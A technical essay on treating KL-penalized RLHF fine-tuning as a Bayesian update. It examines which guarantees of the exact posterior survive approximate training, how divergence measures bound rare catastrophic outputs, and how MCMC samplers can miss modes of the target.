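# Which Alignment Guarantees Survive When Bayesian Training Is Only Approximated

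## Fine-tuning described as a Bayesian update

Fine-tuning is the further training that turns a general-purpose language model into an assistant. One influential account describes it as an application of Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. The model before fine-tuning supplies the prior probabilities, human feedback supplies the evidence, and the fine-tuned model is the posterior, or revised probabilities. Safety arguments rely on properties of the exact update. For instance, it cannot make a rare output common unless the evidence strongly favours that output. Real training only approximates the update, so each argument applies only if the properties it relies on still hold under the approximation.

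### From text to a penalized reward

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability to each possible next token. Multiplying these along a text gives the probability of the whole text, so the model is a probability distribution over texts. The base model, which is the model before fine-tuning, gives an output $x$ the probability $p_0(x)$. Any prompt stays fixed. Token probabilities are almost never exactly zero, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the probability of a whole sequence can be astronomically small.

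A reward $r(x)$ is a number that scores an output $x$. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs, developers train a reward model to predict which one people prefer, and reinforcement learning shifts the language model towards outputs that score well. For mathematics or code, a program that checks the answer can supply the reward.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) observe in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that if fine-tuning only maximizes reward, the optimal model produces the highest-scoring text and nothing else. They call this distribution collapse. It would happen even with perfect exploration and a reward that captured human preferences perfectly, because the optimum itself is degenerate.

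The usual remedy is a penalty for moving away from the base model, and developers measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions $q$ and $p$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)=\sum_x q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}.$$

The KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$ is the average of $\log(q/p)$ over outputs drawn from $q$. It is never negative, because $\log t\le t-1$ gives $\sum q\log(p/q)\le\sum(p-q)\le 0$, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Swapping $q$ and $p$ can change its value. For a trained model $q$ and a target $p^*$, the reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p^*)$, is large mainly when $q$ puts mass where the target has little, while the forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(p^*\|q)$, is large mainly when $q$ misses mass that the target has.

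Fine-tuning with the penalty means maximizing

$$J(q)=\sum_x q(x)\,r(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\|p_0),$$

where $\beta>0$ sets the weight of the penalty. A small $\beta$ lets the reward reshape the base model strongly. (Notation varies: *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) writes the weight as $1/\beta$, so a large $\beta$ there is a small one here. It gives the standard motive for the penalty, which is to avoid over-optimizing the reward model and to preserve fluency and diversity.)

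### Why the objective has a posterior inside it

Define the target posterior as

$$p^*(x)=\frac{p_0(x)\exp(r(x)/\beta)}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_x p_0(x)\exp(r(x)/\beta).$$

The normalizing constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Now write both terms of $J$ as a single sum and take $\beta$ outside:

$$J(q)=\beta\sum_x q(x)\left[\frac{r(x)}{\beta}-\log\frac{q(x)}{p_0(x)}\right].$$

Since $r/\beta=\log\exp(r/\beta)$, the bracket collapses into one logarithm:

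$$J(q)=\beta\sum_x q(x)\log\frac{p_0(x)\exp(r(x)/\beta)}{q(x)}.$$

The numerator equals $Z\,p^*(x)$. Pull out $\log Z$, remember that $q$ sums to one, and the result is

$$J(q)=\beta\left[\log Z-\mathrm{KL}(q\|p^*)\right].$$

Only the last term depends on $q$, so maximizing the penalized reward is equivalent to minimizing the reverse KL to $p^*$. This is variational inference, which searches a tractable family of distributions for the member closest to a posterior that can't be computed. Korbak and colleagues applied this interpretation to fine-tuning language models, building on an older framework called control as inference. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) treats the same optimum as an energy-based model, with the reward as negative energy. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, derives it with a Lagrange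 multiplier and calls it a Gibbs posterior, a generalized Bayesian update in which $\exp(r/\beta)$ takes the place of a likelihood.

The factor $\exp(r(x)/\beta)$ can be interpreted as an actual likelihood. Adding a constant to every reward changes $Z$ but not $p^*$, so we can shift the rewards until none is above zero. Then $\exp(r(x)/\beta)$ lies between 0 and 1, and we can treat it as the probability that an imaginary judge accepts $x$. By Bayes' rule, the probability of $x$ given acceptance is proportional to the prior probability of $x$ times the probability that the judge accepts it, so the posterior is exactly $p^*$.

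### Three outputs

Suppose the model can produce only three outputs, and take $\beta=1$.

| Output | Base probability | Reward | Base × exp(reward) | Target posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.60 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.356 |
| b | 0.39 | 1 | 1.060 | 0.628 |
| c | 0.01 | 1 | 0.027 | 0.016 |

The fourth column adds up to $Z\approx1.687$, and dividing each entry by $Z$ gives the fifth column. The reward multiplies the probabilities of outputs b and c by the same factor, about 1.61, so the odds between them stay at 39 to 1.

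The identity gives the target a score of $J=\log Z\approx0.523$, the base model 0.40, and a model that always answers b only 0.058. Always answering b gets the full reward of 1, but the penalty for distance from the base model subtracts 0.942. Without the penalty, always answering b would be optimal, and so would always answering c or any mixture of the two.

Lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 cuts the probability of a to about 0.00007, while the probabilities of b and c approach 0.975 and 0.025. This is nearly the distribution we would get by conditioning the base model on the answer being b or c. For a pass-or-fail reward, the optimum of the penalized objective approaches strict conditioning as $\beta$ shrinks.

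Rejection sampling can also draw from $p^*$ exactly. It subtracts 1 from each reward, draws from the base model, keeps every b and c, and keeps each a with probability $e^{-1}\approx0.37$. About 62 percent of draws survive, and the survivors follow $p^*$. Korbak and colleagues list this as the simplest of the methods that act at generation time. But if the outputs a developer wants turn up only once in a billion draws, the procedure also keeps only about one draw in a billion. Developers train the model largely to avoid making so many draws.

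### What the exact update guarantees

Five guarantees follow, for finite $Z$ and a fixed reward.

1. There is exactly one target. $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p^*)$ is zero only at $q=p^*$, so no other distribution attains the maximum.
2. Every output that was possible stays possible, and none grows or shrinks beyond a known factor. The ratio $p^*(x)/p_0(x)$ is $\exp(r(x)/\beta)/Z$; if all rewards lie in a range of width $R$, the ratio lies between $\exp(-R/\beta)$ and $\exp(R/\beta)$.
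3. Outputs with equal reward keep their odds. Both probabilities pick up the same factor, which cancels from the ratio.
4. Several rewards applied in turn give the same result in any order, provided each stage starts from the posterior of the stage before. The exponential factors multiply, and multiplication commutes.
5. Uncertainty stays where the reward offers no evidence. Within any set $S$ of equally rewarded outputs the common factor cancels again, so $p^*(x\mid S)=p_0(x\mid S)$; a model split 70–30 between two such answers stays split 70–30.

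Some of these guarantees are weaker than they sound. The hope that rare disasters stay rare rests on the second, which depends heavily on $\beta$. If a disastrous output has a base probability of one in a billion and rewards span a range of 1, then at $\beta=0.1$ the bound allows its probability to grow by a factor of about 22,000, which still leaves it below one in 40,000. At $\beta=0.05$ the factor is about 485 million, and the bound permits a probability of almost one half. The fifth guarantee applies only when rewards are exactly equal. If a reward model scores a hedged answer just 0.1 below a confident one, then at $\beta=0.05$ the odds of the hedged answer fall by a factor of more than seven, even with perfect inference.

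The fourth guarantee fails if developers collect new human comparisons of the half-trained model's outputs, because the second reward then depends on the first stage. Fan makes a similar idealization about models that learn from examples in their prompts, assuming that the order of the examples carries no information, so the exact posterior ignores it. Real transformers (the standard architecture of language models) process the examples in sequence and may answer differently when the order changes, which Fan classes as a deviation of the algorithm from the ideal.

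All five also take the base model and the reward as given. An example from a forum discussion of RLHF shows how badly an exact posterior can behave when the reward is faulty. In the example, the base model gives equal probability to a million ordinary sentences, with rewards spread evenly from 0 to 100, and to one nonsense sentence that the reward model mistakenly scores at 100,000. Conditioning on a reward above 99 produces the nonsense about once in 10,000 draws. The KL-penalized target gives the nonsense most of the mass unless $\beta$ exceeds roughly 7,200, and at that setting the best ordinary sentence is only 1.014 times as likely as the worst. Better training would not help, because the target itself is wrong. Korbak and colleagues explicitly distinguish choosing the wrong target from approximating the right one badly.

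### Posteriors over outputs, over the world and over characters

Alignment arguments use the word "posterior" for distributions over quite different things, and a guarantee about one does not automatically carry over to another.

The output posterior is the $p^*$ of the preceding pages, a distribution over texts. A world posterior is a distribution over hypotheses about the world, given observations. *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment* (Bengio, 2023) proposes quantitative safety guarantees based on this kind of posterior. A character posterior is a distribution over the personas a model might be portraying, with post-training as the evidence.

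Fan's model of learning from examples illustrates the difference between hypotheses and outputs. It has a posterior over tasks, $P(f\mid D)$, where $f$ is a rule linking questions to answers and $D$ is the examples seen so far. It predicts an answer by averaging the answers of all the rules, weighted by that posterior. This averaging loses information, so testing a single answer cannot always distinguish different posteriors. For example, someone certain that a coin is fair and someone who gives even odds to a two-headed and a two-tailed coin both assign probability one half to heads on the next toss. If it lands heads, only the second person predicts heads with certainty from then on.

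The output posterior also differs from the world posterior because its evidence is the approval of an imaginary judge. If annotators like the answer "yes", the reward raises the probability of "yes" even if no one has observed anything about the question. The fifth guarantee therefore protects a model's uncertainty about what to write. It protects honest uncertainty about the world only if the base model's probabilities already expressed that uncertainty and the reward does not change them.

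### Three ways for training to miss the target

The standard procedure approximates $p^*$ rather than computing it by listing all possible texts. As *From Approximation to Emergence* describes it, the model repeatedly samples responses, receives a score that combines reward and penalty, and updates. PPO (proximal policy optimization, an algorithm that restricts how much each update changes the model) is one approximate optimizer of this kind. Fan likewise limits the equivalence to targets and does not claim that practical RLHF attains the optimum. Practical RLHF falls short of the optimum for three reasons.

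The family gap is the error that remains because no setting of the model's parameters reproduces $p^*$, measured as the smallest value of $\mathrm{KL}(q_\theta\|p^*)$ over all parameter settings $\theta$. Korbak and colleagues state that the posterior may lie outside the class of distributions a parametric language model can represent. A toy model from the same forum discussion of RLHF shows how this can cause harm. The model blends three fixed submodules, and in its training data truthful answers also tended to be persuasive, so conditioning on persuasiveness also makes answers more truthful. Reinforcement learning can only change the blend, and no available blend matches the true conditional. It puts all the weight on whichever submodule is most persuasive, which breaks the link with truth.

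When a family gap exists, the direction of the KL matters because each direction leads to a different approximation of $p^*$. Fan proves that supervised training on base-model samples weighted by $\exp(r/\beta)$, an alternative to reinforcement learning, minimizes the forward KL to the same $p^*$. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, likewise treats RLHF as a special case of distribution matching.

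The optimization gap is the part of the error that arises because training does not reach the best available setting. It equals the total error in reverse KL, which is the $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p^*)$ that training achieves, minus the family gap. In one forum exchange, a reader asked whether practical reinforcement learning resembles a Bayesian update at all. Another participant replied that it does so only in the limit, after enough steps to converge, and that how fast large models converge was an open question.

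Gradient bias is a systematic difference between the update the code makes and the gradient of the stated objective. More training does not remove it; the run converges on something else. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) examines how common software handles the KL term. The exact divergence is intractable, so programs estimate it from samples and either subtract the estimate from the reward or add it to the loss, which the software differentiates. Of the four combinations of estimator and placement in the study, only the plain log-ratio $\log(q/p_0)$ in the reward gives an unbiased gradient when the model trains on its own fresh samples. None of the four does when the samples come from an older copy of the model.

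When the same log-ratio is placed in the loss, automatic differentiation ignores the samples' dependence on the model, so the average gradient of the term is $\sum q\,\nabla\log q=\nabla\sum q=0$. The penalty therefore adds noise but does not, on average, restrain the model at any value of $\beta$. Shah and colleagues trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters this way on mathematics problems, with $\beta$ set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. Training became unstable at 0.1 and 1 for the Qwen model, and at 0.05, 0.3 and 1 for the Llama model.

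The bias is subtler in the placement popularized by group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm widely used to train reasoning models. GRPO puts a different estimator, $p_0/q-1-\log(p_0/q)$, in the loss. This trained stably in the same study, so the training curves may not show the bias. For single-token outputs, the average gradient of this term is $-\sum p_0\nabla\log q$, which is the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(p_0\|q)$. The code therefore penalizes the forward divergence from the base model, while the stated objective uses the reverse divergence.

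How much this bias matters depends on the case. In the three-output example, the biased update settles at about 0.368, 0.617 and 0.016, close to the true target. Outputs b and c keep their odds of 39 to 1, so variety among equally rewarded outputs survives in this example. If c alone earns a reward of 1, the exact posterior raises its probability from 0.01 to 0.027, but the biased update raises it to 0.10. This tenfold increase breaks the second guarantee, which caps the increase for rare outputs at a factor of 2.72. With $\beta=1$, an output of base probability $m$ that alone earns a reward of 1 ends up at $\sqrt m$, so one in a million becomes one in a thousand, provided training samples it often enough to get there.

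### The dispute over whether the posterior matters

Korbak also posted the argument on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, where commenters disagreed about whether the exact posterior is desirable. One found it valuable to separate the target from the approximation but thought a model should often end up with no randomness, since the best action is not random. On this view, a developer who wants ten different answers should put variety into the reward, and keeping the model close to web text is something of a hack. The commenter still saw practical uses for the KL term, which keeps the model exploring and slows change enough for the reward model to stay accurate.

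Another participant disagreed and thought it very important that RLHF correspond to some true conditional of the original model. They worried that people may never learn to reward truth itself on hard questions. In that case, staying near existing data guards against optimizing a bad measure until it stops tracking what it was meant to measure. The conditional is also what anyone who wants a model to predict the world would need to extract.

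In his replies collected in *Aligning language models at Anthropic*, Korbak mostly sided with the second view. Web text may already be close to human preferences, in which case the reward model has to be reliable only near that text. He added that a Bayesian "shouldn't trust your reward model blindly". He also allowed that much depends on what the model is for. Someone building a decision-maker may value closeness to the original distribution only as a means, while someone building a question-answering oracle may value it for itself.

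The practical camp also argued, in a point one commenter credited to Jacob Hilton, that a wide range of methods would probably work for now. According to the thread, well-tuned PPO can do without the KL term in the reward because the algorithm already limits how much each update changes the model. Korbak answered that such limits are implicit KL penalties and still amount to updating a prior. This is only loosely true, because PPO's limit compares the model with its own recent version. Many small steps can therefore carry the model far from the base model, and there is no fixed $p^*$ whose odds the limit would preserve.

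Practitioners have often followed the looser reading. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* shows a reinforcement learning run with $\beta=0$ and describes its curves as healthy. It also describes how the first paper to apply RLHF to language models used a controller that raised or lowered $\beta$ during training to hold the KL near a chosen value. The target posterior therefore changed during training. Neither choice is a mistake if the penalty is a practical device, but both matter to an argument that attributes a property of $p^*$ to the trained model.

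One reader asked Korbak whether his result meant that researchers should look for guarantees about the target and worry less about guarantees for the inference, though the reader still expected them to need to understand how inference can fail. Korbak was unsure of the right balance, but judged that "the modelling part is more neglected" and that inference is a generic research problem that would see progress anyway. He had some grounds for calling modelling neglected, since developers rarely write the target down. His view of inference has held up less well, because three years after his paper, Shah and colleagues found that some of the most widely used training code still did not follow the gradient of the objective that yields the posterior.

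## How much a small error can change a guarantee

Suppose someone proves that a trained model $q$ is close to the target posterior $p^*$. The remaining difference may come from any mixture of family gap, optimization gap and gradient bias, and estimating its size is a separate problem. Whether the guarantees of the exact update still hold for $q$ depends on how closeness is measured, because two distributions can be nearly identical by several standard measures while a disaster is ten thousand times more likely under one than under the other.

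As a running example, let $E$ be a set of outputs, such as all answers that would help someone cause a catastrophe. Suppose the exact posterior gives $E$ a probability of one in a million.

### Four measures of closeness

The total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event:

$$\mathrm{TV}(q,p^*)=\max_A|q(A)-p^*(A)|.$$

(*f-Divergence Inequalities*, by Sason and Verdú (2015), uses twice this number.) The reverse KL and the forward KL are both averages of a log-ratio, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A ratio bound is stricter than any average because it requires $q(x)\le C\,p^*(x)$ for every output $x$.

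Total variation and the ratio bound both limit $q(E)$. By the definition of total variation, $q(E)\le p^*(E)+\mathrm{TV}$, and summing the ratio bound over the outputs in $E$ gives $q(E)\le C\,p^*(E)$. If $p^*(E)$ is a millionth, even a small total variation can allow $q(E)$ to be many times larger than $p^*(E)$, whereas the ratio bound still limits the increase to a factor of $C$.

### From a KL bound to an event bound

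The KL divergences need one more step. Write $a=q(E)$ and $m=p^*(E)$. An output in $E$ has probability $a\,q(x\mid E)$ under $q$ and $m\,p^*(x\mid E)$ under $p^*$, so its log-ratio splits into $\log(a/m)$ plus a term that compares the two distributions within $E$. Outputs outside $E$ split the same way. Averaging over $q$ gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\|p^*)=\underbrace{a\log\frac{a}{m}+(1-a)\log\frac{1-a}{1-m}}_{d(a\|m)}+a\,K_{\text{in}}+(1-a)\,K_{\text{out}},$$

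where $K_{\text{in}}$ and $K_{\text{out}}$ are the KL divergences within $E$ and outside it. Neither can be negative, so $d(a\|m)\le\mathrm{KL}(q\|p^*)$. This is a case of the data-processing inequality, which says that discarding information cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart. Here the processing discards everything about an output except whether it lies in $E$. van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, prove the inequality for a whole family of divergences that includes KL.

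For a fixed $m$, the bound on the event's probability is the largest $a$ that satisfies the inequality. For the forward KL, the inequality uses $d(m\|a)$ instead.

| What we know about $q$ | Largest $q(E)$ if $p^*(E)$ is one in a million | Largest $q(E)$ if $p^*(E)$ is one in a trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation at most 0.1 | 10% | 10% |
| Forward KL at most 0.1 nats | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Reverse KL at most 0.1 nats | 1.2% | 0.47% |
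| Ratio $q/p^*$ at most 2 | 2 in a million | 2 in a trillion |

At $a=0.0119$ the first term of $d(a\|m)$ is 0.1117 and the second is −0.0118, so they sum to almost exactly 0.1. In the forward case nearly all of the divergence comes from $-\log(1-a)$, so $a\approx1-e^{-0.1}=0.095$. The forward KL averages over outputs of $p^*$, and only one in a million of those falls in $E$, so it mostly measures the probability that the other outputs have lost. The reverse KL gives a tighter bound because it weights the log-ratio inside $E$, about 9.4 nats here, by $q$'s probability of $E$. But a logarithm grows slowly, so making the target a million times safer lowers the bound only from 1.2% to 0.47% (last column).

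These figures are the tightest possible without knowing more about $q$. If $q$ scales every probability in $E$ by one factor and every probability outside $E$ by another, $K_{\text{in}}$ and $K_{\text{out}}$ are zero and $q$ attains the bound exactly. To ensure that $q$ at most doubles the probability of the one-in-a-million event, the reverse KL would have to be below about 0.0000004 nats, or the forward KL below about 0.0000003 nats.

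Ordinary training code can produce this pattern without an adversary. At $\beta=1$, the biased GRPO update can raise the probability of an output from one in a million to one in a thousand. The exact posterior would raise it only to 2.7 in a million, so the trained model produces the output 368 times as often as the posterior would. Yet the reverse KL between the two distributions is only 0.005 nats, and the forward KL and total variation are both about 0.001.

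### When the model drops part of the target

Now suppose instead that $q$ has lost a region that holds 1% of $p^*$ and has spread that mass proportionally over the rest. The total variation is 0.01, the reverse KL is $-\log 0.99$, or 0.01005 nats, and the largest value of $q/p^*$ is 1.0101. By all three measures, $q$ is close to $p^*$. Only the forward KL shows the loss. It is infinite because $p^*$ gives the region positive probability and $q$ gives it none. Sason and Verdú state the general result that two distributions can be arbitrarily close in total variation while a KL divergence between them is arbitrarily large. For finite sets of outcomes, total variation does give an upper bound on KL divergence, but the bound divides by the smallest probability of any outcome, which is so small for long texts that the bound is useless.

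Forward KL protects a region less than its infinite penalty for exact zeros suggests. Language models rarely assign exact zeros, so a region usually shrinks, and it can shrink drastically while the forward KL stays finite. Reducing the 1% region to one in a million gives a forward KL of about 0.082 nats. A forward KL of 0.1 nats allows the region to fall to about one in six million, so users would practically never see it.

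*The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measures this loss directly. It defines the coverage profile as the share of one distribution's probability mass on outputs that are at least $N$ times less likely under another distribution. The paper proves that this share is at most the forward KL divided by $(\log N)-1$, for $N\ge e$. If the forward KL is 0.1 nats and $N=10{,}000$, at most 1.2% of the target's mass can be on outputs that the approximation makes at least ten thousand times less likely. The bound is tight for a worst-case pair of models, and the example of the shrunken 1% region comes close to it.

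An infinite divergence can also arise between models that behave almost identically. With a pass-or-fail reward, strict conditioning gives every failing output zero probability, so even a model that fails once in a billion answers has infinite reverse KL to the conditioned model. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) proves that as $\beta$ shrinks, the target posterior converges to the strictly conditioned model in total variation and in forward KL, while the reverse KL from the posterior to that model remains infinite.

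Total variation and reverse KL can rank two models in opposite orders. In Dymetman's toy example, three of five outputs pass. One candidate passes 93% of the time and has a total variation distance of 0.07 from the strictly conditioned model. The other passes 98% of the time but puts 88% of its mass on a single output, and its distance is 0.54. Once $\beta$ falls below about 0.064, the second candidate has the smaller reverse KL to the target posterior.

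### Chi-squared divergence, between the average and the maximum

The chi-squared divergence is

$$\chi^2(q\|p^*)=\sum_x\frac{q(x)^2}{p^*(x)}-1.$$

Adding one to it gives the average of the plain ratio $q/p^*$ over outputs of $q$. Large ratios therefore count in full, whereas KL first shrinks them with a logarithm. van Erven and Harremoës place all these measures on one scale, the Rényi divergences, which have an adjustable parameter called the order. KL has order 1, $\log(1+\chi^2)$ has order 2, and the logarithm of the largest ratio has order infinity. The divergence never falls as the order rises, so

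$$\mathrm{KL}(q\|p^*)\le\log(1+\chi^2(q\|p^*))\le\log\max_x\frac{q(x)}{p^*(x)}.$$

Applying the data processing inequality to the event $E$ gives $q(E)\le m+\sqrt{\chi^2\,m(1-m)}$. A chi-squared divergence of 0.1 therefore allows the one-in-a-million event a probability of about 0.03%, roughly forty times less than the reverse KL allows. Because of the square root, making $m$ a million times smaller tightens this bound by a factor of about a thousand, while the KL bound barely changes.

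Birrell, Dupuis and colleagues (2019), in *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events*, explain the difference in terms of moments. Ordinary averages can be controlled by limiting the mean of the log-ratio, which is the KL divergence, but their bounds for rare events require control of all the log-ratio's moments. A bound on the ratio itself would also suffice, but they call this untenable in many cases because $q$ would have to fall off at least as fast as the reference distribution everywhere in the tail. A compromise is to limit the hockey-stick divergence, one of the measures that Sason and Verdú study, which is the largest value of $q(A)-\gamma p^*(A)$ over all events $A$. The probability $q(A)$ can then exceed $\gamma p^*(A)$ by no more than that limit. For the catastrophic event, the limit must be around a millionth to be useful.

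Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) also use chi-squared in alignment training. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, they use it to limit distance from the reference model, not the target, because they find KL too weak to stop a model drifting towards responses that the preference data do not cover. But $\chi^2(q\|p^*)$ is only 0.0101 when $q$ drops the 1% region, so a small value does not rule out missing mass.

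### Long outputs and many uses

Because token probabilities multiply, a text's log-ratio is a sum over its tokens. Averaging that sum over $q$ gives the chain rule:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\|p^*)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{x_{<t}\sim q}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\,\|\,p^*(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\big)\right].$$

Here $x_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$. An error of 0.0001 nats per token adds up over 1,000 tokens to the 0.1 nats in the table. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, therefore advise people who fine-tune language models to think in terms of total KL, not KL per token. Ratio bounds multiply across tokens, so a factor of 1.001 per token grows to about 2.7 over the same text. For the forward KL, the preceding text in the chain rule comes from $p^*$, so the forward error can be small even when $q$ has large errors on unusual passages that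 occur in text sampled from $q$.

Total KL can grow with sequence length without a matching loss of coverage. When Chen and colleagues trained models on a graph-reasoning task, the KL at convergence rose in proportion to sequence length, but the coverage profile did not change with length. They also found that coverage could get worse during training even as KL steadily improved.

KL also adds over independent uses, but the resulting limit on risk depends on whether the uses really are independent. Take 100 conversations with a reverse KL of 0.1 nats each. The target has about a one in 10,000 chance of producing a catastrophe in any of them. If the 1.2% limit applies to each conversation separately, $q$ has up to a 70% chance. If the conversations form one long interaction with shared memory, only the total of 10 nats limits $q$, and 9.2 nats are enough to make a catastrophe certain.

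*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) considers models that receive billions of queries a day. Over a billion queries, the exact posterior would produce the catastrophic output about 1,000 times, a model with a ratio bound of 2 would produce it at most about 2,000 times, and a model with a reverse KL of 0.1 nats could produce it 12 million times. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues warn that a model can give safe responses throughout a small beta test and still reveal dangerous information at the scale of deployment.

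Averaging over prompts hides errors in the same way. A mean error of 0.0001 nats per answer could come from an error of 0.1 nats on one prompt in a thousand and none on the rest. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) similarly argues that training to minimize average loss leaves models prone to very bad outputs on a small set of rare inputs.

### What degrades smoothly and what can collapse

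A small error can only slightly change the average of a bounded score. If a score lies between 0 and 1, such as the share of answers that users find helpful, its averages under $q$ and $p^*$ differ by at most the total variation. Pinsker's inequality bounds the total variation by $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, for either direction of KL. A KL of 0.1 nats limits the change to 0.22, and a KL of 0.001 limits it to 0.022. Reducing the KL by a factor of 100 therefore tightens the limit only by a factor of 10.

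Without the bound on the score, even a vanishing KL may give no protection. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that for any heavy-tailed distribution (one whose extreme values thin out more slowly than any exponential) there is another distribution with arbitrarily small reverse KL to it and an arbitrarily large mean. For example, if the harm from an answer under $p^*$ exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^2$ for $t\ge1$, the mean harm is 2. If the probability of a harm above one million then rises from one in a trillion to one in 100,000, the reverse KL is only 0.00015 nats, but the mean harm rises to about 22. The paper also proves that with light tails, the mean converges to its original value as the KL goes to zero.

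A small reverse KL approximately preserves the odds between common outputs, but not odds that involve a rare one. If the target splits 70–30 between two equally rewarded answers and there are no others, a reverse KL of 0.001 nats keeps the probability of the more common answer between about 68% and 72%. In the three-output example, where exact conditioning keeps b and c at 39 to 1, a model that never produces c has a reverse KL of just 0.016 nats and loses about 3% of the attainable score. Protecting the odds of every pair requires bounding $q/p^*$ both above and below. If this ratio always lies between one half and two, no odds can change by more than a factor of four.

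The cap on how much a rare output can grow depends on the same kind of bound. At $\beta=0.1$, exact conditioning kept the probability of the one-in-a-billion disaster below one in 40,000. With a ratio bound of 2 on $q/p^*$, the probability stays below one in 20,000, but with a reverse KL of 0.1 nats, it can reach 1.8%.

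## Markov chains that miss part of the target

A developer can also approximate the target posterior without any training, by leaving the base model unchanged and using a sampling procedure to draw approximately from $p^*$ each time someone asks a question. Korbak and colleagues treat such procedures as the language-model counterpart of Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of methods that statisticians use for posteriors they cannot compute exactly. MCMC has a theoretical guarantee that no training method has, which is that its samples follow the exact target if the procedure runs for long enough. But the theorem puts no limit on how long that takes, and a chain can appear to have converged while missing a whole region of the target.

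### A proposal and an acceptance rule

A Markov chain is a random sequence in which each state depends only on the one before it. Here a state is a complete output. The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm builds a chain that has $p^*$ as its long-run distribution. From the current output $x$, it draws a candidate $x'$ from a proposal distribution $g(x'\mid x)$ and moves there with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\ \frac{p^*(x')\,g(x\mid x')}{p^*(x)\,g(x'\mid x)}\right\}.$$

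Otherwise it stays at $x$ for another step. The rule uses the target only in a ratio, so the normalizing constant $Z$ cancels and nobody has to compute it.

The simplest proposal ignores the current output and draws a fresh one from the base model. The base probabilities then cancel too, leaving an acceptance probability of $\min\{1,\exp((r(x')-r(x))/\beta)\}$. In the three-output example with $\beta=1$, a chain at output a proposes b with probability 0.39 and always accepts it. A chain at b proposes a with probability 0.60 and accepts it with probability 0.37. If the chain already follows the target, it is at a and moves to b with probability $0.356\times0.39\approx0.139$, and it is at b and moves to a with probability $0.628\times0.60\times0.37\approx0.139$. This equality is called detailed balance. Writing $P(x\to x')$ for the probability of moving from $x$ to $x'$ in one step, it requires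 for every pair that

$$p^*(x)\,P(x\to x')=p^*(x')\,P(x'\to x).$$

Summing both sides over $x$ shows that a chain that follows $p^*$ now will still follow it after the next step. By the convergence theorem, if the chain can also eventually get from any output to any other, and does not cycle through outputs at fixed intervals, then $q_t$, its distribution after $t$ steps, approaches $p^*$ from any starting point.

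### Mixing time and bottlenecks

The mixing time is the number of steps after which the total variation distance between $q_t$ and $p^*$ is below a chosen level, whatever the starting point. The relaxation time is roughly the number of steps the distance takes, in the long run, to shrink by a factor of $e$. It equals $1/(1-\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the second-largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of the matrix of transition probabilities.

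A Markov chain's conductance measures its worst bottleneck. For each region with at most half of the target's mass, we compute the probability that the chain leaves on its next step, given that its current state is drawn from the target restricted to that region. The conductance is the smallest of these probabilities.

Suppose the target has two modes that hold 90% and 10% of its mass. The chain moves freely within each mode, but its chance of leaving the larger one is one in a million per step. Detailed balance then sets its chance of leaving the smaller one at nine in a million, because $0.9\times10^{-6}=0.1\times(9\times10^{-6})$. Each step multiplies the distance from the target by $1-10^{-5}$, so the relaxation time is 100,000 steps. After $t$ steps, a chain that started in the larger mode is in the smaller one with probability $0.1\,(1-(1-10^{-5})^t)$.

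| Steps | Smaller mode's share, starting in the larger | Smaller mode's share, starting in the smaller | Chance that ten chains started in the larger mode have all stayed there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 99.1% | 99.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.95% | 91.4% | 90.5% |
| 100,000 | 6.3% | 43.1% | 36.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 0.005% |

After 1,000 steps, a chain started in the larger mode assigns the smaller mode a probability of about 0.1% instead of the correct 10%. Ten such chains will almost certainly agree on roughly the same wrong answer. Diagnostics that compare chains detect this problem only if at least one chain started in the smaller mode.

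The harm depends on where the chain starts. If it starts in the larger mode, $q_t/p^*$ is at most 1.11, so the chain doesn't make any rare disaster much more likely. It does lose variety, and the forward KL of 0.37 nats reflects that loss better than the reverse KL of 0.10. If the chain starts in the smaller mode, it makes everything there almost ten times as likely as under $p^*$. If that mode held only a millionth of the target's mass, the factor could approach a million.

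One guarantee holds after any number of steps. If $q_t(x)\le C\,p^*(x)$ for every output, then

$$q_{t+1}(x')=\sum_x q_t(x)P(x\to x')\le C\sum_x p^*(x)P(x\to x')=C\,p^*(x').$$

The largest value of $q/p^*$ therefore never rises, and by the same argument the smallest never falls. The base model's probabilities are within a factor of $\exp(R/\beta)$ of the target's, where $R$ is the range of the rewards, so if the chain starts from a draw of the base model, both values stay within that factor of 1. This doesn't ensure that the chain gets closer to the target. If the base model splits its mass evenly between the two modes, the chain still gives the target's smaller mode 49.6% after 1,000 steps.

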